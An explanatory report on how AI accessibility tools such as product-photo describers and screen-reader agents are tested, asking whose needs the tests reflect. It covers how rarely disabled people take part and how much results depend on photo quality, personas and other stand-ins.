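# Whose needs AI accessibility tools are tested against: inclusive design and the participation of disabled people in evaluation

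## What is judged when an AI accessibility tool is tested?

An AI accessibility tool is an AI system meant to remove a barrier for disabled people. Some describe images for blind people, some caption speech for deaf people, and others simplify text or check websites for barriers. These tools could serve a very large group. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Disability* (2023) puts the number of people with a significant disability at 1.3 billion, or 16% of the world's population. Developers, researchers and buyers test the tools to find out whether they work, and the results depend a good deal on how they set up the tests.

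A blind woman can't tell by touch what is in a can from her cupboard. Pineapple chunks and tomato puree come in cans that feel alike, as the instructor points out in Hadley's *identifying products*, a workshop for people with sight loss. A few years ago she might have used Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, who can tell a caller whether a can holds coconut milk or chicken soup (LAist, 2023). Now she can photograph the can and have an AI app describe it. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analysed a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind and found that 76% of the blind and low-vision (BLV) people who use AI descriptions use them for object details such as what is in a can.

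Many of these apps run on a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. The app sends the photo to the model with an instruction to describe it, and the phone speaks the description the model generates. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, gave four such models the same blurred photo that a blind person had taken of a can of Great Value light red kidney beans.

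| Model | Contents according to the caption | Right that it is a can | Right brand | Right contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Great Value light red kidney beans | yes | yes | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Dole sliced strawberries in syrup | yes | no | no |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Great Value tomato soup | yes | yes | no |
| Molmo 72B | Honeysuckle Hill turkey chili | yes | no | no |

Depending on which column counts, four, two or one of the models worked. The woman in the kitchen wanted to know the contents, so for her only one did. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and a current one might read the same label without trouble, but a tester would still have to choose which column to count.

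### Removing a barrier and being operable

One question about the can app is whether it removes a barrier, meaning that the woman finds out what is in the can. Another is whether she can operate it, meaning that she can find the shutter button, notice that the photo went through, and get back to the answer if she missed it. People often confuse the two because both are called accessibility.

Many blind people operate phones and computers with a screen reader, a program that speaks the content of the screen. *The Accessibility Capability Boundary* (Jahangir and Ishii, 2026) describes how a browser turns a web page's code into a tree of elements and derives from it an "accessibility tree", which the screen reader reads instead of the picture that sighted people see. If a developer draws the send button as an arrow and gives it no name in the code, a sighted user sees the arrow, but the screen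 reader can say little more than "button".

Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), in *More Than Just Access*, interviewed 19 BLV users of generative AI and heard about this kind of failure, such as unlabeled prompt fields and copy functions that did not work. One participant could hear the screen reader speak the answer but could not find it again to copy it. Dey and colleagues call accessibility a threshold condition, because if someone cannot operate the interface, there is no conversation to rate. Their participants also said that things had improved a lot over time. The interviews probably understate the problem, though, because the researchers picked people for their experience and frequency of use, and someone who gave up on an unusable app would not have qualified. Users' own complaints fill in part of the gap. *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools* (2026)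 groups such complaints, and the largest group, 262 reports, concerns screen readers and other assistive technology (the hardware and software that disabled people use to do a task). One user of VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, had no way to know when the tool had finished its response.

A user can also operate an AI tool without trouble and still get a useless answer. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes a user who told ChatGPT they were blind and asked for screen reader instructions for sharing an Excel document. ChatGPT's reply included the advice to "click the green button."

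Operability also matters for systems that were not built as accessibility tools. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026), the full account of the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, reports that 10% of disabled respondents met an accessibility barrier while learning to use AI, compared with 4% of nondisabled respondents. One blind respondent had to take a computerised English test to win a contract. The test sternly warned against having other applications open, so the respondent closed the screen reader and hired a friend to click the buttons.

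Garg and colleagues sent photos straight to the models, which is a sensible way to compare captions but doesn't show whether a blind person can use the apps built on those models. An audit of an app's buttons helps answer that question but doesn't assess the captions, so a buyer needs both reports.

### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation is a planned test that ends in a judgement of how well a system does something. Whoever plans one has to decide who the users are, what tasks they do, what material the system receives, what to measure, what the pass mark is, and who judges. Each of these can be decided in many ways, even when the test involves something as simple as a can.

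The users in a test could be blind adults who photograph products every week, people who lost their sight last year, or sighted people in blindfolds. A test may also have no live users. Garg and colleagues first surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people about their needs, then ran the test itself on photos from an existing collection. Blind people's needs also differ. Some of the 86 had physical disabilities that made it hard to hold a camera steady, and one wrote that for many people blind since birth, "how to deal with photos completely escapes us." Disabled people in general differ much more. The 1,070 disabled respondents to the American Foundation for the Blind's survey selected 2,135 disability types in total, about two each, and chose chronic health conditions and mental health conditions more often than blindness. Only nine people reported an intellectual disability, so even a survey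 of that size provides very little information about them.

Identifying what is in a can, checking it for an allergen, reading its expiry date and finding the right can in a shop are different tasks. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, 68.6% of respondents said they would mostly or always rely on AI alone to read a food label, but only 37.2% would do so for allergens and 27.6% for expiry dates. The researchers could not score ingredient lists or expiry dates because the photos did not show them reliably. An app could therefore do very well on their benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) and still be no help with expiry dates.

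A tester might use the manufacturer's product shot, a photo by a blind person, or live video. Garg and colleagues started from VizWiz, a collection of photos that blind people took. They kept only images that at least three of five paid online workers could caption, and dropped photos with more than one product. This is reasonable because they needed an answer they could verify, but it leaves out people with several products in front of them, such as someone with three cans on the counter.

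Their strict measure required a caption to get the product, brand and variety right, because survey respondents had complained about captions like "beans" that didn't say what kind. But "beans" would be enough for someone who only wants to avoid adding pineapple to spaghetti by mistake. The choice of measure can also reverse a judgment about operability. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a review of earlier studies, includes a comparison that tested two chatbots, both now long out of date, with two automatic checkers, AChecker and WAVE. Google's Bard passed AChecker, but WAVE found 26 problems in the markup that tells screen readers what each control does. ChatGPT failed AChecker but had none of those problems in WAVE.

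Testers must also decide what counts as a pass. Nearly half of the people Garg and colleagues surveyed needed two to four minutes to get the information they wanted, and most needed two or three photos. Whether a correct answer on the third photo is a pass depends on the alternative. One user told the American Foundation for the Blind that the app Be My AI often identified cans and packages more accurately than other scanners or readers, which is a pass if those tools are the standard. That standard may be too low for the respondent whose app mistook canned pears for canned peaches and whose husband is very allergic to peaches, because an error rate that is tolerable for identifying soup may not be tolerable when a mistake could cause an allergic reaction.

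The last choice is who judges the output. For Garg and colleagues, four researchers scored the captions without knowing which model had written each one. They agreed closely on a shared trial batch (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.859, where 1 is perfect agreement). The whole team was sighted. Someone has to see the label to catch beans described as strawberries, but only the woman in the kitchen can tell whether the answer gave her what she wanted. The two kinds of judge may well differ. Hanuschock and Silverman report that 59% of disabled users rated AI image descriptions "mostly accurate", against 52% of nondisabled users, but 21% of blind and low-vision users had been harmed by a mistake, against 9% of nondisabled users. The ratings for AI captions went the other way, with 50% of disabled users and 59% of nondisabled users choosing "mostly accurate". Silverman and colleagues take this pattern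 to mean that disabled people detect caption errors more easily than description errors.

That is plausible, since a blind person often has no way to check a description, but the figures don't prove it. The disabled group that rated the descriptions included 168 sighted people with other disabilities. Blind and low-vision people also use descriptions far more often, and for things like medicine labels, so more of them would be harmed even if the tool made mistakes at the same rate for everyone.

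### The medical and social models of disability

These choices reflect a disagreement about what disability is. In the medical model, disability is in the person's body or mind. The woman cannot read the label because her eyes do not work, and the remedy is to treat her eyes or make up for her lack of sight. The social model, which British disability activists developed in the 1970s, separates the impairment (she does not see) from the disability (she cannot find out what is in the can). On this view, she is disabled because the can is labelled only in print.

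The World Health Organization's position is somewhere between the two. Its fact sheet describes disability as the result of an interaction between a health condition and environmental and personal factors. WHO's topic page *Disability* lists negative attitudes, inaccessible transport and limited social support among these factors. An older WHO fact file describes people as "disabled by society, not just by their bodies", which still gives the body some part in disability.

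The medical and social models lead to different tests. A tester who follows the medical model would ask how much of the missing sight the app restores, with a sighted person's performance as the standard. A tester who follows the social model would ask whether this person can find the beans in this kitchen with this phone, and might also ask whether an app is the right remedy. To identify prescription medicines, for example, some of the people Garg and colleagues surveyed use ScripTalk, which relies on a radio chip, instead of AI.

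If disability arises between a person and a setting, an accessibility tool can only be judged for a particular person in a particular setting. The same app can work for a woman at home and fail her in a supermarket. The survey by Garg and colleagues fits this view. About two thirds of respondents would mostly use AI to read a food label, but 54.7% leaned towards sighted human help for finding a particular product in a shop. One respondent noted that a human helper may already know where to go.

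Jahangir and Ishii put the idea into a formula by defining a utility U(S, u, e), a number between 0 and 1 for how well a system S serves a user u in an environment e. The environment covers bandwidth, hardware and the reliability of the connection. They count a user and environment as within reach if some system of the given kind achieves U ≥ θ, where θ is a minimum threshold. The formula's main use is to show that calling an app "accessible" leaves out the user, the environment and the threshold. The paper consists of theory and two prototypes, and nobody has measured the weights that U would need. The user profile is also crude. It rates sight, movement, cognition and hearing with one number each, where 1 means full ability, so it again measures people against a norm, as the medical model does.

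### Universal, inclusive and ability-based design

Designers have their own answers to what a good product owes its users, and each implies a different test.

Universal design aims for a single design that everyone can use without adaptation. The term comes from the American architect Ronald Mace, a wheelchair user, and the idea developed around buildings and physical products, where a doorway usually has to have one width for everyone. The natural way to test the can app against this aim is to give the same version to as wide a range of people as possible and see whether they can all use it without add-ons.

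Inclusive design starts from the range of human differences and involves the people whom designers usually leave out. Inclusive Design Research Centre's *What is inclusive design?*, from a centre at OCAD University in Toronto, sets out three dimensions:

- Recognise diversity and uniqueness. Digital products can be "one-size-fits-one", so that each person gets a configuration that suits them within one shared system. The Centre's example is a blind person who does not read braille and has some remaining sight, so that the pictures on a page help. An app that treats every blind user as a listener would fail this person.
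- Use an inclusive process and inclusive tools. The design team should include, and take guidance from, people who have difficulty with the existing designs, and should ask at every round "who is still missing?"
- Aim for a broader beneficial impact. Designers should consider effects beyond the immediate user, since no design decision stands alone.

A test in this spirit would have to look at people one by one, because an average hides the person for whom no configuration works. It would also have to look at who took part in the design. For the can app, the third dimension might mean asking whether manufacturers lose interest in better labels once an app can read the bad ones. Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre, writes in the Centre's *The Three Dimensions of Inclusive Design, Part One* that the framework contains no testable criteria or ordered checklist,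 because inclusive design is about diversity and complexity. It is consistent with this view that no product ever finally passes, but a buyer who has to choose between two apps is left without a verdict. That is one reason fixed checklists such as the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) still appeal to people.

In ability-based design, the system adapts to what a person can do. Elavsky (2023), in *Option-Driven Design*, explains the idea, which comes from Jacob Wobbrock and colleagues, through "ability assumptions". Every system is designed around assumptions about what its user can do; a mouse, for example, requires a hand and fingers that move in a certain way. When an assumption is wrong, the user can struggle along or get assistive technology that bridges the gap, but ability-based design changes the system instead. A camera is designed for someone who can see what is in the frame.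 Microsoft's app Seeing AI partly removes that requirement by beeping as a product or its barcode comes into view. Of the people who commented on the beeps to Garg and colleagues, 14 were positive and 27 were negative or mixed, and one of them compared the search for the barcode to "a game of hot and cold".

Success here means that the system adapts to the person rather than the person to the system, so a tester would count how many times the woman had to turn the can or retake the photo, as well as check whether the final caption was right. Elavsky sees limits to the approach, since many devices cannot sense how someone is using them, detecting a user's abilities raises privacy problems, and an automatic change can create a new barrier that the user never agreed to. The alternative is to let people choose their own settings, but then they have to know that a setting exists, find it and spend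 time on it. A test of an app with good settings should therefore start before anyone has switched them on.

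## Who takes part in the tests now, and can others stand in for disabled users?

Many tests of AI accessibility tools involve no disabled people. The clearest count comes from *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility*, the 2026 review of studies in which researchers used language models to find, fix or explain barriers on the web. The abstract puts the number of studies at 38, but the method section describes how the reviewers narrowed 807 search results down to 33, and the participant table also covers 33, so that is the better figure. Going by the labels in the table, the studies break down like this:

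| Who took part | Studies |
|---|---|
| Disabled people, sometimes alongside others | 9 |
| Students, sometimes alongside developers or reviewers | 4 |
| Accessibility experts | 3 |
| The researchers themselves | 2 |
| Designers, reviewers or "general participants" | 3 |
| Nobody | 12 |

The 12 studies without participants relied on automated audits, existing datasets or expert inspection. The labels may slightly undercount disabled people. The 12 students in one study tested a lecture assistant for blind and low-vision students, so they were probably blind or low-vision themselves, and accessibility experts can be disabled too. Even so, most of the studies probably included no disabled users.

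Only 135 of the 1,019 participants in the table are labelled as disabled. Of these, 132 were blind or low-vision and three were deaf or hard of hearing. One study had a single low-vision participant and 34 students. No participants are labelled as having physical, speech or cognitive disabilities. Another study looked for usability problems in a habit-tracking site on behalf of "ID users", presumably people with intellectual disabilities, but its participants were three reviewers and ten students.

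The problems researchers chose to work on are skewed in a similar way. Missing or vague image descriptions came up in 21 studies and poor colour contrast in 16, but missing captions in only one. This may be partly because language models are well suited to writing descriptions.

Sears and Hanson had already complained in *Representing Users in Accessibility Research* (2012) that accessibility studies kept appearing without representative users. Mack and colleagues reviewed 506 papers from 2010 to 2019 in *What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?* (2021) and found that over 43% concerned blind and low-vision people. The median size of groups of disabled people or older adults was 13 participants. In the nine recent studies with disabled participants, the median is 15. The two sets of papers cover different topics, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the groups have grown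 much.

A benchmark can also leave disabled people out through its questions. In *MAP*, Armitage, Tsochantaridis and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems can help people with access needs plan visits to places in Zurich. In workshops that included disabled people, participants said that accuracy was a primary concern and that they wanted detailed explanations backed by evidence. But Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the test questions by combining a disability type, an accessibility feature and a place, for example to ask whether a certain building has wheelchair-accessible parking.

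To keep the requests realistic, the researchers matched the mix of features to their data on 4,514 places. Of these places, 82.7% had evidence of at least one feature related to mobility, 11.7% related to vision, 6.2% related to cognition and 4.4% related to hearing. But these figures reflect what venues and websites record, which is different from how often people need each feature. Armitage and colleagues acknowledge that such sources include ramps and step-free entrances more often than features for deaf people. With this mix, a system could get nearly every question about hearing loops wrong with little effect on its average score.

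With web search switched on, the best system gave a "useful and safe" recommendation for only 141 of 600 requests. Of 900 questions about a named place, the system with the most safe answers answered 213 safely and contradicted the place data on 251. The main results aren't broken down by disability, so a deaf visitor can't tell from them which system to use. Armitage and colleagues say that real requests may be shorter and vaguer than the test requests, may be full of typing errors, and may concern the whole journey rather than just the building.

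### Why disabled users are missing

Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, interviewed 25 people who work on AI products at one large technology company, including data scientists, safety analysts, product managers and user researchers. All of them thought it was important to include disabled people, but many described obstacles.

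Some of the obstacles concern data. One data scientist found that part of a speech dataset was unintelligible. A coworker said the recordings most likely came from people with speech disabilities, but nobody could confirm this or had a plan for such data, so the data scientist left them out. Any test on the remaining recordings would overstate how well the system works for the people whose recordings were removed. These users are also unlikely to complain because, as another data scientist pointed out, people who can't use a voice product can't give feedback through it.

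Recruiting is also difficult. One team aimed for 10% of participants to identify as disabled, or two people in a study of 20, and counted any disability. The standard screening form had three questions about disability. When an image model produced problematic pictures of people with limb differences, the team thought about looking for colleagues with prosthetic limbs but could not find a group, even in a large company. A researcher who wanted to study users of assistive technology spent so long getting approval, under rules meant to protect participants, that the team had moved on.

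The company also has two sets of guidelines that sometimes conflict. Its accessibility guidelines are detailed and cover traditional screens, buttons and captions. Its newer "responsible AI" guidelines cover harmful output, and in practice the reviewers who apply them concentrate on gender, race and sometimes age. One safety analyst said of disability that "we never focused on" it. In one case of conflict, a team wanted blind people to be able to ask questions about images, but a safety filter blocked inappropriate content such as pornography, even though sighted users could see those images. A safety reviewer could count the blocked description as a success, while an accessibility reviewer could count it as a failure.

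Volunteers fill some of the gaps. Employees from various groups, including disabled employees, test models in an informal programme outside their official jobs, and an association of disabled employees collects feedback on products. One manager found that nobody was responsible for accessibility on a new AI product and did the work herself for about six months, until the company created a role for it. Such arrangements are fragile, and several interviewees had lost their accessibility contacts in layoffs and reorganisations.

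The interviews cover a single company, and usually one person per team. Some people volunteered because they cared about the problem, so teams without such a person could well be doing worse.

### Simulated impairment, carers and experts

When no disabled users take part, testers often use a stand-in, a person or program that takes the disabled user's place. The oldest kind is a nondisabled person with a simulated impairment, such as a sighted person in a blindfold. A blindfolded tester will quickly notice if the can app confirms a photo only with a green tick.

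A blindfolded tester mainly lacks the skills that blind people develop as they adapt. *Examining Augmented Virtuality Impairment Simulation for Mobile App Accessibility Design* (2025), which defends simulation as a design tool, warns that many simulations emphasise the first difficulties of becoming disabled, and that designers may then overcompensate in ways that people who have adapted dislike. It proposes calibrating the simulator to the adapted abilities of the target users. *ToPSen* (2025), on blind and sighted programmers, goes further, reporting that there is little evidence that disability simulation works and that participants often come away feeling helpless rather than understanding disabled people's lives.

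A sighted person who has just put on a blindfold lacks the habits of experienced screen reader users and would probably get stuck in places where they would not. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight blind and low-vision people and eight sighted people doing the same 60 everyday tasks on Windows computers. The blind and low-vision participants had used screen readers for 14 years on average. They moved around with keyboard shortcuts, tried another route when one failed, and often repeated an action to check that it had worked before going on. They also differed a great deal from each other. One needed 448 actions to format a Word document, and another needed 39.

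Some simulators use image filters to show designers roughly what a person with a certain eye condition might see. One visually impaired participant in the evaluation of one simulator, *VIP-Sim* (2025), felt that it could not reproduce their impairment and said, "I always say, ask the people."

*Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) tested a filter that simulates low vision, although with AI models rather than designers looking at the filtered images. It used published reading tests of 56 people with low vision. For each person, the filter removed the detail they could not see, based on the smallest letters they could identify on an eye chart and their sensitivity to contrast. The models then tried to read sentences through the filter. For five of the seven models, the average smallest readable print came within about one eye-chart line of the real readers' average. For individual readers, the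 filter was less accurate, by one to two chart lines, than simply assuming that a person can read sentences at the size of the smallest letters they can identify. Someone with macular disease, which damages the centre of the retina, can often identify single letters but not read a sentence at the same size, and the two measurements don't capture that. A designer could perhaps use a filter like this to reject very small print, but not to decide whether a particular customer can read a label.

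Carers and relatives are another possible stand-in, though none appear in the review's participant table. A carer can observe things that researchers cannot observe in a laboratory test, such as whether the app is still in use after three months or which mistakes happened at dinner time. In health research, relatives often answer questionnaires for patients, and their answers tend to match the patients' own more closely on visible things such as walking than on pain or mood. The same probably applies here. A husband may know that his wife stopped using the can app but not that she stopped because it was tiring to listen to. Carers also have their own interests, and one who gets fewer phone calls because of an app may like it more than its user does.

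Accessibility experts know the standards, the browsers and the assistive technology, and they can test a product systematically. The accessibility trainer Nicolas Steenhout argues in *AI can operate a screen reader. What does that actually test?* (2026) that an expert can tell whether a problem comes from the product, the browser or the screen reader, which most users have no reason to know. Experts are less good at predicting what a product is like for somebody with different habits. Steenhout cites a 2026 survey of screen reader users by WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, in which 72.1% of advanced users but only 41.4% of beginners said they would look for information on a long page by going through the headings first. An expert who navigates by headings could therefore pass a page on which beginners get lost. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) also refers to empirical work in which judgements based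 on guidelines did not necessarily match the problems that disabled users had. Many experts are themselves disabled, but a blind expert's experience does not represent that of all blind users.

### AI personas of disabled people

An AI persona is a description that tells a model whom to imitate, such as "You have low vision." The model then answers questions as that person, and a designer can run a thousand such interviews in an afternoon. Sun, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Persona-L has Entered the Chat*, built a tool that uses posts from public forums to let designers chat with personas of people with Down syndrome. The tool puts abilities first, because personas that list only impairments tend towards stereotype. Six designers tried it. Sun and colleagues saw potential for increasing empathy, but also a need to show where the material came from and to balance abilities against constraints.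 Because the judges were designers, the evaluation can't show whether the personas resembled people with Down syndrome.

Chen compared personas with measured people, which is a much harder test. Each model received a persona with one low-vision reader's eye-chart result, contrast sensitivity and diagnosis. It then copied out sentences, each with a stated print size, and stopped where that reader would supposedly stop. The sentences were always legible to the model, so any failure had to come from the persona. The baseline was the same crude assumption as before, that people can read sentences at the size of the smallest letters they can identify. That assumption is off by about a line and a half on an eye chart.

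None of the three leading models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol) did better than the crude assumption. They mostly just used the eye-chart number from the prompt. For macular disease, the personas from all three models read smaller print than the real readers could, so a designer who relied on them would choose type that is too small for people with that condition. The prompt contained enough information to do better, since a simple statistical formula based on the same three facts could partly predict which readers would do worse than their eye-chart result.

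Chen also compared personas with television viewers. All 19 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two-line subtitles to three-line ones, but only 14 of the 27 hearing English viewers did. Every persona preferred two lines, regardless of whom it imitated, and so did every model without a persona. The deaf personas matched the deaf viewers because two lines was the models' default answer, which a test of deaf personas alone would not have revealed. The personas also varied much less than the viewers did. When choosing between two ways of breaking a subtitle into lines, individual viewers picked the better break anywhere from 23% to 100% of the time. The spread among personas was 8 to 20 times smaller, and zero for Claude Opus 5.5.

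A separate experiment helps to explain the failures. Chen gave 14 models photos of objects that were either blurred or clear, and paired the clear photos with a persona whose eyesight matched the blur. Blurring the photos reduced every model's accuracy, in seven of them by about as much as in people, but describing the poor eyesight had no effect on any model. At the worst eyesight described, people were no better than chance, while the models still named between 84% and 98% of the objects. *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods* (2025) similarly found that models can explain colour blindness but still answer like someone with normal colour vision when shown the dot patterns that opticians use to test for it.

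Models can still provide useful information about disabled people when asked for estimates. When Chen asked the three leading models to estimate how many people with a given eyesight would recognise the objects, their estimates showed 80% to 98% of the real loss. So a designer might learn more by asking a model what proportion of people would struggle with a label than by asking it to pretend to be one of them. Such an estimate is still one number for a group. In related tests on visual illusions, some estimates were badly wrong, and only data from people could show which ones.

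Models imitate people better when given some of those people's real answers. In an earlier study of 40 people with low vision, summarised by Chen, a model's agreement with each person was 0.59 whether it was given a minimal prompt or a description of the person's vision. One example of the person's own answers raised it to 0.70. In Chen's subtitle test, models that saw ten of a viewer's choices predicted the other twenty about as well as a simple formula that used the same ten, and removing the persona made no difference. In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, Kim, An and colleagues (2025) first studied the navigation preferences of blind and low-vision participants, then expanded the results into a large set of simulated preferences. This can extend a small study, but the simulated preferences can't include a need that none of the original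 participants had.

Chen's personas were short, fixed templates, and a richer description might work better. Some of the groups were also very small, and the one for the rarest type of colour blindness had only four people. But the failures occurred across reading, colour and subtitles, and step-by-step reasoning did not help in the reading and blur tests.

### AI agents that operate a screen reader

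Several research teams now have AI agents, which can operate a computer by themselves, test interfaces the way a disabled user might. The agent tries a task, such as booking a flight or renaming a file, and the testers look at where it gets stuck. This can reveal barriers that only appear during use. *TaskAudit* (2025) has an agent carry out tasks in phone apps through a program that imitates a screen reader. It found buttons whose spoken label didn't match what they did, cluttered navigation, and misleading or missing feedback. *ScreenAudit* (2025) gives a reason to include the screen reader. A language model can guess how an interface might work for a screen reader user, but it can't try out the interaction, and it may invent problems without real screen reader output.

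Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues gave their 60 tasks to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. In one setup the agent could use the mouse, and in another it had only the keyboard, with a screen reader running, to approximate how blind people work. It could still see the screen in both setups.

| Average per task | Sighted people | Agent with mouse | Blind and low-vision people | Agent with keyboard only |
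|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 99.1% | 78.3% | 84.6% | 41.7% |
| Time in seconds | 92 | 325 | 211 | 651 |
| Arrow and Tab key presses | 5.5 | 22.5 | 129.6 | 77.9 |
| Keyboard shortcuts | 0.8 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 7.0 |
| Characters typed | 14.6 | 44.6 | 36.1 | 125.6 |

The keyboard-only agent failed at more than half of the tasks, although blind and low-vision people completed most of them. A developer who treated each failure as a barrier would have recorded many false alarms. The agent typed long commands where people moved through menus, and after an error it often started again, while people fixed the last step. Sometimes it did everything except press Save. When the agent was instead shown a magnified part of the screen, as some low-vision people see it, it completed 28.3% of the tasks.

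Newer models would probably complete more of the tasks, but they wouldn't necessarily be better stand-ins. None of the eight blind and low-vision participants managed to record a chosen part of the screen, because this required complicated shortcuts they didn't know, while all eight sighted participants did it by dragging with the mouse. An agent that knows every shortcut would complete this task and report no barrier. As agents improve, they should raise fewer false alarms but may miss more barriers that stop people.

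The agent in *InterA11y* (Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues, 2026) checks web pages against ten WCAG requirements rather than imitating a user. It uses tools that press keys, follow the focus (the element that will respond to the next key press) and check whether error messages appear. It found 79% of the errors that experts had labelled on real web pages. Because the experts' labels were the standard, the score could not reflect difficulties that users have but the ten requirements don't cover. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their test cases are unlikely to include every situation in which a disabled person meets a barrier.

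Steenhout points out that an agent has advantages over a person even when it uses real screen reader output. It is given the goal before it starts, may have direct access to the page's structure, and doesn't have to remember where it is while the next announcement is already playing. It may also take a different route each time, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed. He recommends that testers record only what happened, for example that an agent completed a checkout using captured output from the NVDA screen reader in Chrome. Reporting that the checkout passed screen reader testing would be a much broader claim.

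### The case for stand-ins

The best argument for stand-ins is that they can test an app every time it changes. Developers change an app every week, and a panel of blind people would not want to check each time whether the send button still has a name. *TaskAudit* proposes running its agent whenever a screen changes, so that programmers can review its reports before release. A missing button name is the same defect whoever finds it, and anyone can confirm it in the code. Even Steenhout, who firmly opposes replacing people, advises teams to first fix the obvious problems that tools can detect, so that disabled testers can spend their time on the ones the tools missed.

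Stand-ins can also help designers examine their assumptions. *NeuroDivSim* lets designers edit an explicit model of how a neurodivergent person might use an interface and see the effect of each assumption in a fixed task. Its developers do not claim that it speaks for neurodivergent people or shows how individuals behave. Such a simulation can help designers prepare better questions for real participants.

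Another argument for using stand-ins is that the same few disabled people may get too many requests. One interviewee in the study by Moharana and colleagues worried about overburdening small groups. This concern is reasonable, but it is a reason to spare people the dull work, and in the cases above, many disabled people were never asked to take part.

Replacing human participants with an AI agent may not save money. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues paid all their participants $30 an hour and recorded 40.4 hours of work, or about $1,200 for 960 attempts at a task. The Claude agent, which acts step by step on screenshots, cost about $3,060 for 180 attempts. The figure for people leaves out recruitment, preparation, breaks and the researchers who watched each session, and AI prices may fall. Personas are much cheaper because they only answer questions, but Chen learned almost nothing from them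 beyond the facts in the prompt. For teams with little money for human testers, Steenhout suggests spending it on the tasks where failure has serious consequences, such as signing in, recovering an account or making a payment.

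## How much do results change when the test material comes from disabled people?

Disabled people can influence a test without attending it if it uses their photos, recordings or videos. Garg and colleagues measured how this affects the scores of models that describe images. Blind people took all the photos in the test. Some were as sharp and well framed as those in most image benchmarks, while others were blurred, rotated or cut off at the edge. The difference in scores between the two groups shows how much a benchmark of clear, well-framed photos can overstate how well a model will work for a blind user.

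### Clear and flawed photos of products

In the survey before the test, about two thirds of those who answered the question said that taking a good photo was the hardest part of the process. The error they encountered most often was an accurate caption that left out something they needed. For example, one person wanted the colour name of a lipstick, but the caption gave every detail except that.

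The strict measure of product, brand and variety allowed spelling mistakes and synonyms, such as "soft drink" for "soda". A caption was wrong if it called fried chicken grilled chicken or a 12-ounce can a 12-pack. Four researchers spent more than three months reviewing and labelling the flawed photos. The team also scored 7,436 captions by hand, one from each of four models for each of 1,859 photos.

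The researchers sorted the photos using the judgements of five paid online workers who had looked at each one for an earlier project. They counted a photo as clear if at least four workers saw nothing wrong with it and no more than one named any particular fault, then removed any in which they themselves noticed slight blur or glare. They counted a photo as flawed if at least four workers reported a fault. They left out photos on which the workers were split. This left 729 clear photos and 1,130 flawed ones.

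| Model | Clear photos | Flawed photos | All photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 74.9% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 71.7% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 44.1% | 60.6% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 36.1% | 56.0% |

Garg and colleagues report the clear and flawed results, and the last column follows from them. Overall accuracy is the sum of each group's share of the photos times the accuracy in that group. For GPT-4.1, this is:

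(729 / 1,859) × 98.5% + (1,130 / 1,859) × 74.9% = 38.6% + 45.5% = 84.1%

Counting correct captions also gives 84.1%, or (718 + 846) / 1,859. The same model therefore scores 98.5%, 84.1% or 74.9% depending on which photos the tester includes, and all three figures are correct. If nine out of ten photos were clear, it would score 96.1%. A buyer who sees only the overall score can't tell what mix of photos produced it.

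The choice of photos also changes which model looks better. Molmo beat Llama by five photos out of 729 when the photos were clear, but Llama was eight percentage points ahead on flawed photos. A developer who wanted an open model that runs on the user's own device, and who tested only clear photos, would have had a slight reason to pick Molmo, even though it does worse on the flawed photos blind people often take.

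The faults affected the models differently:

| Fault | Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| All three | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |

Rotation did the least harm to three of the models and the most to Molmo, although this result is based on only 55 photos. Of the flawed photos, 59% had more than one fault, and GPT-4.1 was right on 69.4% of these.

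Garg and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to estimate the effect of each photo fault separately. Across the four AI models, blur reduced the odds of a correct caption by 88.3%, bad framing by 84.5% and rotation by 79.5%. Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, so accuracy falls by less than these percentages. For a clear photo of a simple package, the statistical model predicts that GPT-4.1 gives about 38 right answers for each wrong one, an accuracy of about 97%. Blur lowers the odds to about 4.5 and the accuracy to 82%.

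Small differences between photos can matter a lot. All four models failed on a blurred photo of a rotated box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, with half of the M outside the picture. Three of the four got it right when a second photo, also blurred and rotated, showed the whole M. It is hard for someone who can't see the M to know that moving the phone slightly would fix the problem.

Survey respondents complained about cans and rounded bottles, but rounded labels alone made no clear difference to accuracy. GPT-4.1 was right on 77.1% of flawed photos with a rounded label and on 73.9% of those with neither a rounded label nor a large panel of text. Rounding may have mattered little because the test asked only for the product, brand and variety, which are usually on the front. The person who complained about eye drop bottles wanted the instructions, which wrap around the side.

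### What the Garg results leave out

The researchers removed photos that most workers could not describe and photos in which they could not identify the product themselves. This probably made the scores too high, because a sighted person could still read the remaining flawed photos with some effort. Requiring flawed photos to have an obvious fault probably made the scores too low, because it left out many slightly blurred photos that a model might handle well. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

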